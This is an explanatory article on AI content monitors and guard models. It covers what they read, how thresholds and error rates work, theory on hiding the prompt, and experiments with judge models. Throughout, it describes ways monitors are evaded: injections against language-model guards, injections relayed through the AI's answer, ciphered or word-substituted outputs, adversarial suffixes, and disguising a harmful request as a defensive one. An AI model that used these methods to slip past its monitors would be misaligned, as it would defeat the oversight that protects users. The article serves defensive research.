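# What AI monitors lose when they cannot see the prompt

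## What a monitor can be shown and what can be hidden from it

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads part of an AI system's traffic and decides whether to flag or block it. Companies put monitors between their chatbots and users because training alone does not prevent every harmful answer, and some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get answers that the system's safeguards should prevent. Some monitors run before the system starts writing and can block the request. Others run while it is writing and can cut the answer off, or run afterwards and send doubtful answers to a human reviewer.

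A monitor's designer has to choose what it reads. An input classifier reads only the prompt, an output-only classifier reads only the AI system's answer, and an exchange classifier reads both. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and their transcripts contain far more than one prompt and one answer. The designer may then give the monitor a partial view, which deliberately leaves out some parts of the transcript.

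Whether an answer is harmful often depends on the prompt, which is a reason to show it to the monitor. But a hostile user can write the prompt to mislead the monitor. Hiding the prompt prevents that attack but also withholds information, and how worthwhile this is depends on the content and the attacker.

### One leaflet, four views

Suppose a user pastes in a racist German leaflet from the 1930s and asks for an English translation to use in a school history lesson. The AI system translates it faithfully, and the exchange is harmless.

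An input classifier sees the German text, the request and the stated purpose, but it runs before the AI system has answered. The system might decline, translate the text and add a page of historical background, or produce something nastier than the original, so the classifier's verdict is a prediction. The verdict also depends on the user's unverified claim about the lesson.

Suppose an AI system translates a page of racist propaganda into English, and a classifier sees only the output. An opening line such as "Here is the translation" would give the classifier a clue. Without one, nothing on the page marks it as a translation, and the classifier has to guess whether the AI system composed the text or reproduced it from another source, and for whom. Philosophers distinguish between using words to assert something and mentioning them in order to quote or discuss them, and here the page doesn't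 show which the AI system is doing.

A second user might ask for a leaflet to hand out in the street and get the same page, word for word. That exchange would be harmful, even though the first was harmless. Harm of this sort is context-dependent, so nobody can judge it from the answer alone. An output-only classifier receives identical text in both cases and cannot treat them differently.

An exchange classifier sees the German original, the request and the English translation, so it can check whether the translation follows the original and whether the AI system added anything of its own. It still can't confirm that the translation is for a history lesson, since anyone can type "for a history lesson".

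As an example of the partial view, suppose the user gives the job to an agent, which opens a scan of the leaflet, translates it and saves the result to a class folder. A monitor might see only some of this. According to its current documentation, OpenAI's moderation service covers the arguments an agent passes to a tool and the output the tool returns, but not the tool's name, description or schema (the specification of what the tool accepts). It would score the English text passed to a tool, but the score would not reflect whether that tool saves a file or publishes a web page, unless the arguments happened to reveal this.

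A monitor that checks an answer as it streams also cannot see the text still to come. It may flag the teacher's leaflet before it reaches a closing paragraph that explains how the propaganda worked.

### Errors, thresholds and fair comparisons

Flagging the teacher's translation would be a false positive, and letting the street leaflet through would be a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Because these rates have different denominators, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is tiny. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10% would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones.

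Many monitors produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and their operators pick a threshold *t* at which a score becomes a flag:

- false positive rate at *t* = harmless items scoring *t* or more ÷ all harmless items
- false negative rate at *t* = harmful items scoring below *t* ÷ all harmful items

Raising *t* never increases the first rate or decreases the second. If an output-only classifier gives the leaflet page 0.8, no value of *t* handles both the teacher and the street campaigner correctly. A threshold of 0.7 blocks the teacher, and a threshold of 0.9 lets the campaigner through.

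The right threshold for a monitor depends on what happens when it flags something. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company runs small, fast classifiers that catch nearly everything in domains such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then reviews what they catch. A false positive from a small classifier therefore only uses some computing time, whereas one from a monitor that blocks answers leaves the user without an answer.

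Thresholds also make it easy to compare two monitors unfairly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model with three labels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the application. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so switching modes amounts to moving a threshold. The report measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to an open-source chatbot, the largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of labelled prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. A rival model, PolyGuard, scores 71.5 on ToxicChat and 90.3 on Aegis, so the mode determines which model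 wins on each set. Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. With a single mode for all seven sets, it averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

Measures that ignore the threshold and score only how well a monitor ranks harmful items above harmless ones can mislead in the other direction. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces the guard model LLaDA-Guard, found that Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score of the models it compared. Yet Qwen3Guard fell behind LLaDA-Guard on two sets of prompts when each model had to give a yes-or-no verdict.

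To compare two monitors fairly, a tester runs both on the same harmless traffic, adjusts each threshold until both flag the same share of it, and then counts the harmful items each one misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) matched their systems this way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Matching is important in experiments on hidden prompts because a monitor without the prompt may flag more of everything, or less of everything. At a fixed threshold, one error rate then improves and the other worsens, and an engineer could undo much of this change by moving *t*. Only a difference that remains after rematching measures how much the prompt helped the monitor.

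Even matched comparisons have two limitations. First, a rate matched on everyday chat is weak evidence about teachers with leaflets, who are rare in everyday chat. Second, both error rates depend on knowing which items are harmful. For the test set in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three people read each prompt and response together and labelled the pair. Their agreement on whether the response was harmful was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *WildGuard* used the majority label and dropped items on which no two labellers agreed. Scoring an output-only classifier against labels like these is the right way to measure what it loses without the prompt, but the standard is hard to meet because the labels draw on text the classifier never received.

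### Injection and obfuscation

When considering how hiding the prompt affects a monitor, it helps to distinguish two properties that people often group together as "robustness."

An injection against the monitor is text that an attacker places where the monitor will read it, in order to change the monitor's verdict. A jailbreak targets the AI system instead, although one prompt can carry both. Injection is possible because many monitors are language models, which receive their instructions and the material under review in the same form, as text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly available guard model, to put the operator's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of whether user messages could override those instructions. On one such test, the smaller version followed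 the operator's instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. The larger version followed them 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, a use it advises against, so the figures are not error rates for classification. They do show that text can steer such a model, and that training it as a guard did not make it harder to steer in this way.

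In output obfuscation, the user gets the AI system to word its answer so that the harmful content is hard to recognise, for instance by using a cipher or replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't plant instructions to the monitor in the answer, so a monitor that resists one attack can still fail against the other. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists ciphers and word substitutions separately from prompt injection among the most successful strategies in a week-long public challenge to its safeguards.

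Hiding the prompt from the monitor blocks the most direct route for an injection, since the user's own words no longer reach it. A relayed injection can still reach the monitor through the AI system's answer, but the attacker must first get the AI system to repeat the planted text.

When an answer is obfuscated, hiding the prompt from the monitor can only hurt or make no difference. If the prompt sets up the code, a monitor that can't see the prompt has a coded answer and no key. If the answer uses a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, the monitor loses little. The history teacher's case resembles the missing key, even though it involves no attack, because the text that explains the answer is in the prompt.

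### What moderation services and guard models read

Automated moderation began with monitors that score a text by itself. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave online comments a toxicity score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin, and the plugin's documentation shows the API's weakness. At the default threshold, the standard model flags a post that tells a friend "I love you" with a swear word in the middle. The plugin also offers a "severe toxicity" model, which lets that post through. Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

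OpenAI's moderation service is the main current successor to this approach. A developer can submit a text on its own or request scores along with a generated answer, in which case the service scores the input and output separately. OpenAI warns that the service can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, a milder form of the leaflet problem, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating as the underlying model changes.

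Guard models, which are language models that developers train to classify conversations, usually read the prompt and the answer together. Meta's Llama Guard series uses the usual format. For Llama Guard 4, the latest in the series, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires developers to leave out the answer when they want a verdict on the prompt, and to include the prompt when they want a verdict on the answer, because the prompt "provides important context for the evaluation". The template contains an instruction to judge only the last message. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard model that checks answers sentence by sentence as they stream, receives the user's query along with an instruction to judge only the answer. Qwen3Guard likewise judges the latest message in the context of its dialogue, and NVIDIA's guard model takes a prompt and an optional response and labels each. Some checks require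 both the prompt and the answer, such as the test in IBM's Granite Guardian for whether an answer responds to what the user asked.

A developer who follows a current guard model's instructions will, in most cases, have an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. An instruction to judge only the answer does not change that, because the prompt is still in the text the model reads, where it can supply context and can also carry an injection.

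gpt-oss-safeguard leaves the decision to the developer, who supplies a written policy and the content to classify under it: a user message, an answer or a full chat. In Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, which its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents, the content is a single string with no separate place for a response. If the developer passes in only the answer, the same model becomes an output-only classifier.

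The best-known deliberate use of an output-only classifier to guard a chatbot is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which paired it with a classifier that read only the input. The designers knew that an answer in a private code could defeat a classifier that never saw the prompt, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up such a code. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together.

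## What theory says about judging an answer without its prompt

Anthropic's switch to an exchange classifier let its monitor use the prompt when judging an answer. Elementary probability theory shows when access to the prompt can lower a monitor's error rate, and therefore what a designer gives up by hiding it.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose a prompt *x* produces an answer *y*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the exchange is harmful, given both texts. The monitor is wrong with probability *r* if it passes the answer and 1 − *r* if it blocks it. An ideal monitor picks the verdict less likely to be wrong, so its probability of error on this exchange is min(*r*, 1 − *r*).

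An output-only classifier doesn't have *x*. The most it can know about the answer is *s*(*y*), the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over the prompts that lead to *y*, with common prompts counting for more than rare ones. Its lowest error on *y* is min(*s*, 1 − *s*). With E standing for the average over all traffic:

- lowest error with the prompt = E[min(*r*, 1 − *r*)]
- lowest error without the prompt = E[min(*s*, 1 − *s*)]

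An ideal classifier that sees only the output never has a lower error rate than an ideal exchange classifier, which also sees the prompt. When several prompts lead to the same answer, the output-only classifier must give all of these exchanges the same verdict. An exchange classifier could do the same and make the same errors. But it can also give a different verdict for some of the prompts, and an ideal one does so only where this reduces the error.

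The two errors are equal when no prompt would change the best verdict on *y*. Suppose two equally common prompts lead to the same answer, and the chance of harm is 10% after one and 30% after the other. Then *s* is 20%, the best verdict is to pass the answer in both cases, and the error is 20% with or without the prompt. Reading the prompt gives the classifier a more accurate estimate of the risk but doesn't change the best verdict. If the chances are 10% and 90% instead, *s* is 50%. A classifier without the prompt is then wrong half the time whichever verdict it gives, while the best classifier with the prompt is wrong 10% of the time.

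The same inequality holds whenever someone discards part of a classifier's input. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a function that drops the minus sign from negative numbers. If only the sign separated two classes, no classifier can separate them afterwards.

Operators rarely regard a miss and a false positive as equally bad. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, proved the inequality for any way of scoring errors, so it still holds when the two errors have different weights. But the weights affect which prompts would change the verdict. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false positive, the best verdict switches from pass to block once *r* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4 the switch comes at 20%, so the prompts with a 10% and a 30% chance of harm now need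 different verdicts. Hiding them therefore makes the monitor's verdicts worse, which it didn't do when the errors counted equally.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to gain unless the same choice would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. His proof is the best known, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

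### One answer given a thousand times

Suppose an AI system explains the same software flaw to 1,000 users in the same words. Ten of the users are malicious and the other 990 want to protect their own systems, so the chance of harm, *s*, is 1% for every copy. An output-only classifier can either pass every copy, which means 10 misses, or block every copy, which means 990 false positives. Blocking is better only if the operator considers a miss more than 99 times as bad as a false positive.

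Now suppose the monitor can read the prompts, and with them it correctly flags 80% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 8 malicious users, misses 2, and also blocks about 10 harmless ones.

That makes about 12 errors, slightly more than the 10 from passing everything. An operator who weighted all errors equally would do better to ignore these prompts, because fewer than half of the users they implicate are malicious. Blocking the implicated users becomes worthwhile once a miss is about 1.25 times as bad as a false positive. It remains the best policy until a miss is about 490 times as bad, and beyond that blocking everybody is better.

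The prompt's contribution is clearer when the two monitors are compared at the same false positive rate. An output-only classifier cannot distinguish between 1,000 identical answers, so if its operator also allows it about 10 false positives, it can only block 1% of the answers at random. On average it misses 9.9 of the 10 malicious users, while the monitor that sees the prompt misses 2.

These figures assume that the malicious users are candid or careless. Some will disguise their purpose by writing the kind of prompt that a harmless user would write. If a share *f* of them succeed, the monitor misses about 2 + 8*f* of the ten:

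| What the monitor does | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything, without the prompt | 10 | 0 |
| Blocks everything, without the prompt | 0 | 990 |
| Uses the prompt; no malicious user disguises the purpose | 2 | about 10 |
| Uses the prompt; half of them do | 6 | about 10 |
| Uses the prompt; all of them do | 10 | about 10 |

Seeing the prompt helps a monitor catch attackers only when they fail to make their prompts look harmless. If every attacker succeeds, a monitor that keeps blocking based on the prompt catches none of them and still turns away 10 harmless users.

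Disguising a harmful request can take very little effort. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote instead that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked what strategies to expect, it listed some, with examples. They point out that a malicious user could send the second version.

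Mattsson and colleagues also use a small game to show the value of distinguishing between users. A defender and an attacker search for a treasure that lies in one of two places. If only one of them picks the right place, that person gets it all. Otherwise, they get half each. An adviser who knows the location and tells only the defender raises the defender's average share from 1/2 to 3/4. An adviser who can't distinguish between them has to tell both or neither, so the defender's average share stays at 1/2.

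In some other games, the adviser can help the defender alone by revealing only selected facts. An AI system may therefore have better options than answering in full or refusing, even when it doesn't know who is asking. But their main theorem sets a limit for a class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides need help to work out their best strategies. In these games, public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also always lets the attacker find his.

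According to Mattsson and colleagues, the value of knowing a user's history depends on what the AI system can verify and on how hard it is for an attacker to imitate a defender. The same is true of a prompt. An attacker can claim to be a security engineer in one sentence. A long working session on a real codebase is harder to fabricate, although an attacker will make the effort if the answer is valuable enough.

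### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality compares ideal monitors, and real ones can get worse when they have more to read. The same problem occurs in much simpler classifiers. In *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a study of how to diagnose the sheep disease scrapie, the classification error fell and then rose as the researchers added features, although the theoretical error can't rise. Rimanic and colleagues likewise found that when training data are limited, the benefit of a smaller or better organised input can far outweigh the information lost. A prompt may contain thousands of words with little bearing on harm, and a developer has a limited number of examples for teaching a monitor which words to disregard.

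The text that a language-model monitor reads can also mislead it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) analysed monitors that read an AI system's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They proved that reading this reasoning never lowers the accuracy of an ideal monitor, but they identified two sources of error in real ones. An "information gap" occurs when the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the system will do, and an "elicitation error" occurs when the monitor misjudges the result even if it knows what the system did.

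A monitor that reads a finished answer has nothing left to predict, so elicitation error is the main concern. Anwar and colleagues expect this error to dominate for current models anyway. They give examples of monitors being distracted by misleading rationalisations or hijacked by injections, and a prompt can contain both kinds of text.

The choice between showing and hiding the prompt then comes down to a comparison. Let *a* be the error that a real monitor adds to the ideal when it reads the prompt, and *b* the error that it adds when it doesn't. Hiding the prompt lowers the total error if

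*a* − *b* > E[min(*s*, 1 − *s*)] − E[min(*r*, 1 − *r*)].

The right-hand side is the prompt's value to an ideal monitor, which is never negative. It is zero when the prompt would never change the best verdict, so any distraction at all is then a reason to hide the prompt. It is large for translated leaflets, so hiding the prompt would help only if the prompt were very distracting. The theory gives no value for *a* or *b*, so the question needs experiments.

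The inequality also assumes a fixed mix of prompts and answers, but attackers change their prompts once they know what the monitor reads. The statistician David Blackwell proved that added noise never helps a decision-maker who is observing nature, which doesn't react to being observed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains how this fails when other players do react. Two firms that choose their production levels at the same time earn equal profits. If one firm can see the other's choice before making its own, the observed firm produces more, and the observer has to cut back and earns less than if it had seen nothing.

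Mattsson and colleagues constructed a similar case with an AI adviser that shares the defender's goals and can inform her privately. The attacker anticipates the advice and changes his attack, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. She would avoid the loss if the adviser could commit in advance to staying silent.

Hiding the prompt is a commitment of this kind, since an attacker then knows that the monitor will never read the cover story in it. A designer could try to get the same effect by showing the prompt and telling the monitor to disregard the user's claims. An ideal monitor would follow that instruction, so seeing the prompt could never make it perform worse. If the monitor is a language model, the commitment is only as reliable as the model's resistance to persuasion.

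### How hostile text reaches a monitor

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how injection against a language model differs from older injection attacks, where the software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. For example, a database program can accept a customer's name in a field that it never executes, but a language model has no such field.

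A relayed injection takes one more step than a direct one, and it can start with someone other than the user. A third party may plant an instruction on a web page, which an agent then opens and quotes in its answer to an innocent user.

To illustrate the effect of the extra step with invented figures, suppose a planted instruction changes the monitor's verdict 30% of the time when the monitor reads it, and the AI system repeats the instruction intact in 20% of attempts. Hiding the prompt then cuts the attacker's chance per attempt from 30% to 6%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 97% to 46%. Real attempts are not independent, because an AI system that refuses once will often refuse again and an operator may ban the account. Even so, a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is higher than 6%.

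Hiding more of the prompt cannot stop users from influencing the monitor indirectly, because their words influence the answer and the monitor reads the answer. This influence would end only if the AI system's answers did not depend on what users wrote.

Hiding the prompt can also hide evidence of an attack. An attempt to instruct the monitor is strong evidence of bad intent, since ordinary users have no reason to make one. An exchange classifier that resists the instruction can use it to identify the attacker. An output-only classifier sees the instruction only if the AI system repeats it.

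### Formal limits on filters

Several groups have proved that certain kinds of filter cannot be perfect. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give the result most directly relevant to hidden prompts. They consider a filter that reads only the answer and judges it by its meaning. They assume that the AI system can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when a user asks, and that a harmful text remains harmful after the transformation if the recipient can undo it.

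Under these assumptions, the filter cannot tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Any innocent-looking answer might be a harmful one in another form, and the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that either every output is permissible or none is. The result applies to answers of limited length, like those real systems produce.

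Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not apply to a filter that also reads the input, but two of their other results do. One follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every possible computer program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. The other concerns users who ask for the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations. Each part may be acceptable on its own, and a filter that checks one exchange at a time never receives all the parts together.

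The output-only result is less drastic for ordinary use, because it counts an answer as forbidden if the answer *could* be a harmful text in disguise, whereas a monitor's error rate depends on how often it is one. In the notation used earlier, the argument gives a reason to think that *s*(*y*) is above zero for every answer, but it does not show that *s*(*y*) is high enough to justify blocking. A bread recipe, for example, is almost never a harmful text in disguise. The argument also assumes that the attacker has an AI system that carries out the transformation accurately. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made arithmetic mistakes, and that tools such as code interpreters could make this assumption hold.

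Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, found a limit that remains even when a monitor can see the prompt. Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but cannot be solved without a set amount of computation. If such puzzles exist, then for some AI systems, a prompt filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the system. Many real monitors are in this position because operators want them to use much less computation than the systems they check.

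Their theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect. It applies even to a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer, and that may run for longer than the AI system. For any AI system, there is a second system of similar speed, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second system's harmful outputs from the first system's ordinary ones.

These theorems prove that troublesome systems exist, but not that any deployed chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the systems in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They argue, however, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter outside the model will stop every attack, though it doesn't help estimate how often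 an ordinary user with an ordinary jailbreak will succeed.

Amer and colleagues ask when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the AI system can produce any finite text, such a guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Their guard may read the prompt, but this makes no difference because they define a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs, so an answer is forbidden after every prompt or after none. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompts are useless for judging the translated leaflet, whose harm depends on the prompt.

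Amer and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out a perfect guard for real systems, which limit the length of their answers. For any such limit, a perfect guard exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. They also note that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes.

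But a guard with a low average error can still allow large losses when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose adversaries account for a share *α* of all uses, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they succeed. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is then at least *ασλ*, however accurate the guard is on average. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, one hostile use in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, the loss averages at least $10 per use.

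### Combining two monitors

Since no monitor is perfect, an operator may run two and block an answer if either flags it. A harmful answer then gets through only if both monitors miss it. Suppose one misses 20% of harmful answers and the other misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 20% × 10% = 2%. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the weaker monitor also misses every harmful answer that the better one misses, so the pair misses 10%, the same as the better monitor alone.

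Most real pairs fall in between. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two monitors' failures, the pair misses 5.6%, nearly three times as much as if they failed independently.

Whether safeguards fail together matters more as their number grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if the safeguards always fail together. Dung and Mai therefore argue that developers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

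Two monitors built from similar language models are unlikely to fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of software development in which AI models write, defend and test the code, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. An attacker also searches for inputs on which both monitors fail, so failures that are weakly correlated on everyday traffic may be more strongly correlated under attack.

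Under the same rule, the two monitors' false positive rates nearly add. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless answers and the flags are independent, the pair flags 1.99%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise at least one monitor's threshold, and that monitor then misses more harmful answers. At the same false positive rate, the pair's improvement over a single monitor would therefore be smaller than the fall from 10% to 2% suggests.

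Combining an exchange classifier with an output-only classifier is promising because they have different weaknesses. A cover story in the prompt can mislead only the exchange classifier, while a code defined in the prompt mainly hides harmful content from the output-only classifier. Relayed injections and harmful answers that neither model detects can still get past both.

This protection also means that the teacher's leaflet translation is blocked whenever the output-only classifier flags it, even if the exchange classifier has correctly judged the exchange harmless. The operator could instead block an answer only when both monitors flag it. If their errors were independent, false positives would fall to 0.01%, but the pair would miss nearly as many harmful answers as the two miss rates added together. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the pair would miss 28%. A prompt that fooled the exchange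 classifier would also be enough to release the answer, even if the output-only classifier flagged it.

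## Controlled tests of judge models with and without the prompt

The most direct test of whether a real monitor does better with the prompt is to show a judge model the same answer twice, once alone and once with the prompt. A judge model is a language model or classifier that decides whether an answer is harmful. Companies use judge models as monitors, and researchers use them to count how often jailbreaks succeed.

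### A three-way comparison from 2024

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested judges on the request alone, the answer alone and both together. They used 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless ones that GPT-4 wrote, on topics such as changing motor oil and playing the ukulele. Three small open models (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2) answered the requests. The main judges were Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-4.

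In the hardest version of the test, each harmful request ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that an algorithm has tuned until the answering system complies. The judges' F1 scores on these requests favour neither view consistently:

| Judge | Answers from | F1 without the prompt | F1 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Vicuna | Llama-2 | 91.0 | 78.8 |
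| Vicuna | Mistral | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Llama-2 | Vicuna | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | 88.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2 | Mistral | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4 | Llama-2 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | Mistral | 82.5 | 86.2 |

Counting two easier versions, in which the harmful requests had no suffix or an untuned one, there are nine comparisons for each judge. Vicuna and Llama-2 each scored lower with the prompt in eight of the nine. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored higher with the prompt in six and never scored lower. Reading the prompt can't make an ideal judge less accurate, and the strongest judge in this experiment came closest to that ideal.

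### Refusals flagged because of the prompt

The small judges did worse with the prompt largely because they flagged refusals. When the harmful requests had no suffix, Llama-2 refused all 100 of them, so all 100 of its answers were harmless and every flag was a false positive. In a set like this, the F1 score reveals the number of errors, because a judge that correctly passes a share *r* of the answers scores 2*r*/(1 + *r*). As a judge of its own refusals, Llama-2 scored 91.3 with the prompt, which means that it passed 84 and flagged 16. The same calculation for the other judges gives these counts:

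| Judge | Refusals flagged without the prompt (of 100) | Refusals flagged with the prompt (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft's Azure moderation service | 0 | 12 |
| Llama-2 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama-3 | 29 | 10 |

Llama-2 and the Azure service seem to have flagged some answers because of what the request said. Vicuna did the same with its own answers. Going by its scores, it flagged 18 of its 96 refusals when it saw the prompts and 3 when it didn't. Llama-3 showed the opposite pattern. A refusal often names the thing it refuses to help with, and seeing the prompt may have helped Llama-3 recognise the answer as a refusal.

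Blocking a flat refusal does little damage, since the user gets a different refusal instead. Blocking does more damage if flags count against the user's account or if the blocked answer was useful. The labelling form for *WildGuard*, the dataset described earlier, gives an example of a useful answer, which warns that starving yourself is dangerous and recommends seeing a medical professional. Han, Rao and colleagues asked labellers separately whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was a refusal and whether the answer was harmful. With such labels, a tester can pick out harmless answers to harmful requests and count how many a guard model flags with and without the prompt.

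More recent evidence comes from guard models, but it is less direct. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. Their precision and recall figures imply that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each flagged about half of the harmless exchanges when they read only the prompt. When they also read the answer, the rates fell to about 8% for Llama Guard 3 and 3% for WildGuard. So when these guards can read the answer, they mostly don't flag it just because the prompt looks bad.

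The averages could still hide a problem with refusals. Only 120 of the 1,000 test prompts were plainly harmful requests, and most of the other prompts labeled malicious were injection attempts. Mishra and colleagues don't report which prompts led to the false positives. If all of Llama Guard 3's false positives had come from the 120 harmful requests, it would have flagged more than half of the answers to them. Extra training on pairs from the same collection reduced its overall false positive rate to about 1% and raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 45% to 88%, so developers can probably train much of this error away. The guards always saw the prompt, so the study measures the effect of adding the answer and doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose without the prompt.

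### Relayed injection

Brown and colleagues expected a judge that reads only the answer to be harder to attack, because the user's text doesn't reach it directly. To test this they used relayed injections meant to produce a verdict of "safe". Vicuna and Llama-2 each judged their own answers:

| Model | What the judge read | AI system complied | AI system complied and judge passed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
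| Vicuna | Answer only | 67% | 67% |
| Vicuna | Prompt and answer | 80% | 21% |
| Llama-2 | Answer only | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-2 | Prompt and answer | 48% | 6% |

The judges caught more of the successful attacks when they saw the prompt, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Without the prompt, Vicuna passed every answer in which the attack had worked on the AI system, and Llama-2 passed about nine in ten. With the prompt, Vicuna passed about a quarter and Llama-2 an eighth. The prompt probably helped because it showed the judges both the harmful request and the odd instruction to copy a string of text.

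The AI systems complied more often when the judge could see the prompt, even though a judge that runs afterwards can't affect what they write. Fewer harmful answers got through in that condition anyway, so the difference in compliance doesn't explain the result. It does suggest that the attack itself differed between the conditions. Brown and colleagues tuned only one injected string for each judge, and strings vary a lot in strength. When they tried three combinations of strings against Llama-2 in another attack, the combined success rate ranged from 20% to 44%.

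Their labelling of harm also favours the judge that sees the prompt. They counted an answer to a harmful request as harmful if it contained no refusal words, so a vague or useless answer could count as a success for the attacker. One of their printed examples of a successful attack opens with a warning that hacking is illegal, then gives two steps too general to help anyone. A judge could reasonably pass this answer if it read nothing else, but seeing the request gives it an easy reason to flag the answer, and the labelling rule counts that flag as correct.

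Part of the gap for Vicuna may come from a stricter threshold when it sees the prompt. It flagged 1 to 4 in 100 harmless exchanges without the prompt and 8 to 13 with it. Matching the false positive rates would narrow the gap, but probably not by much, because the miss rates are so far apart. Llama-2 flagged no harmless exchanges with or without the prompt.

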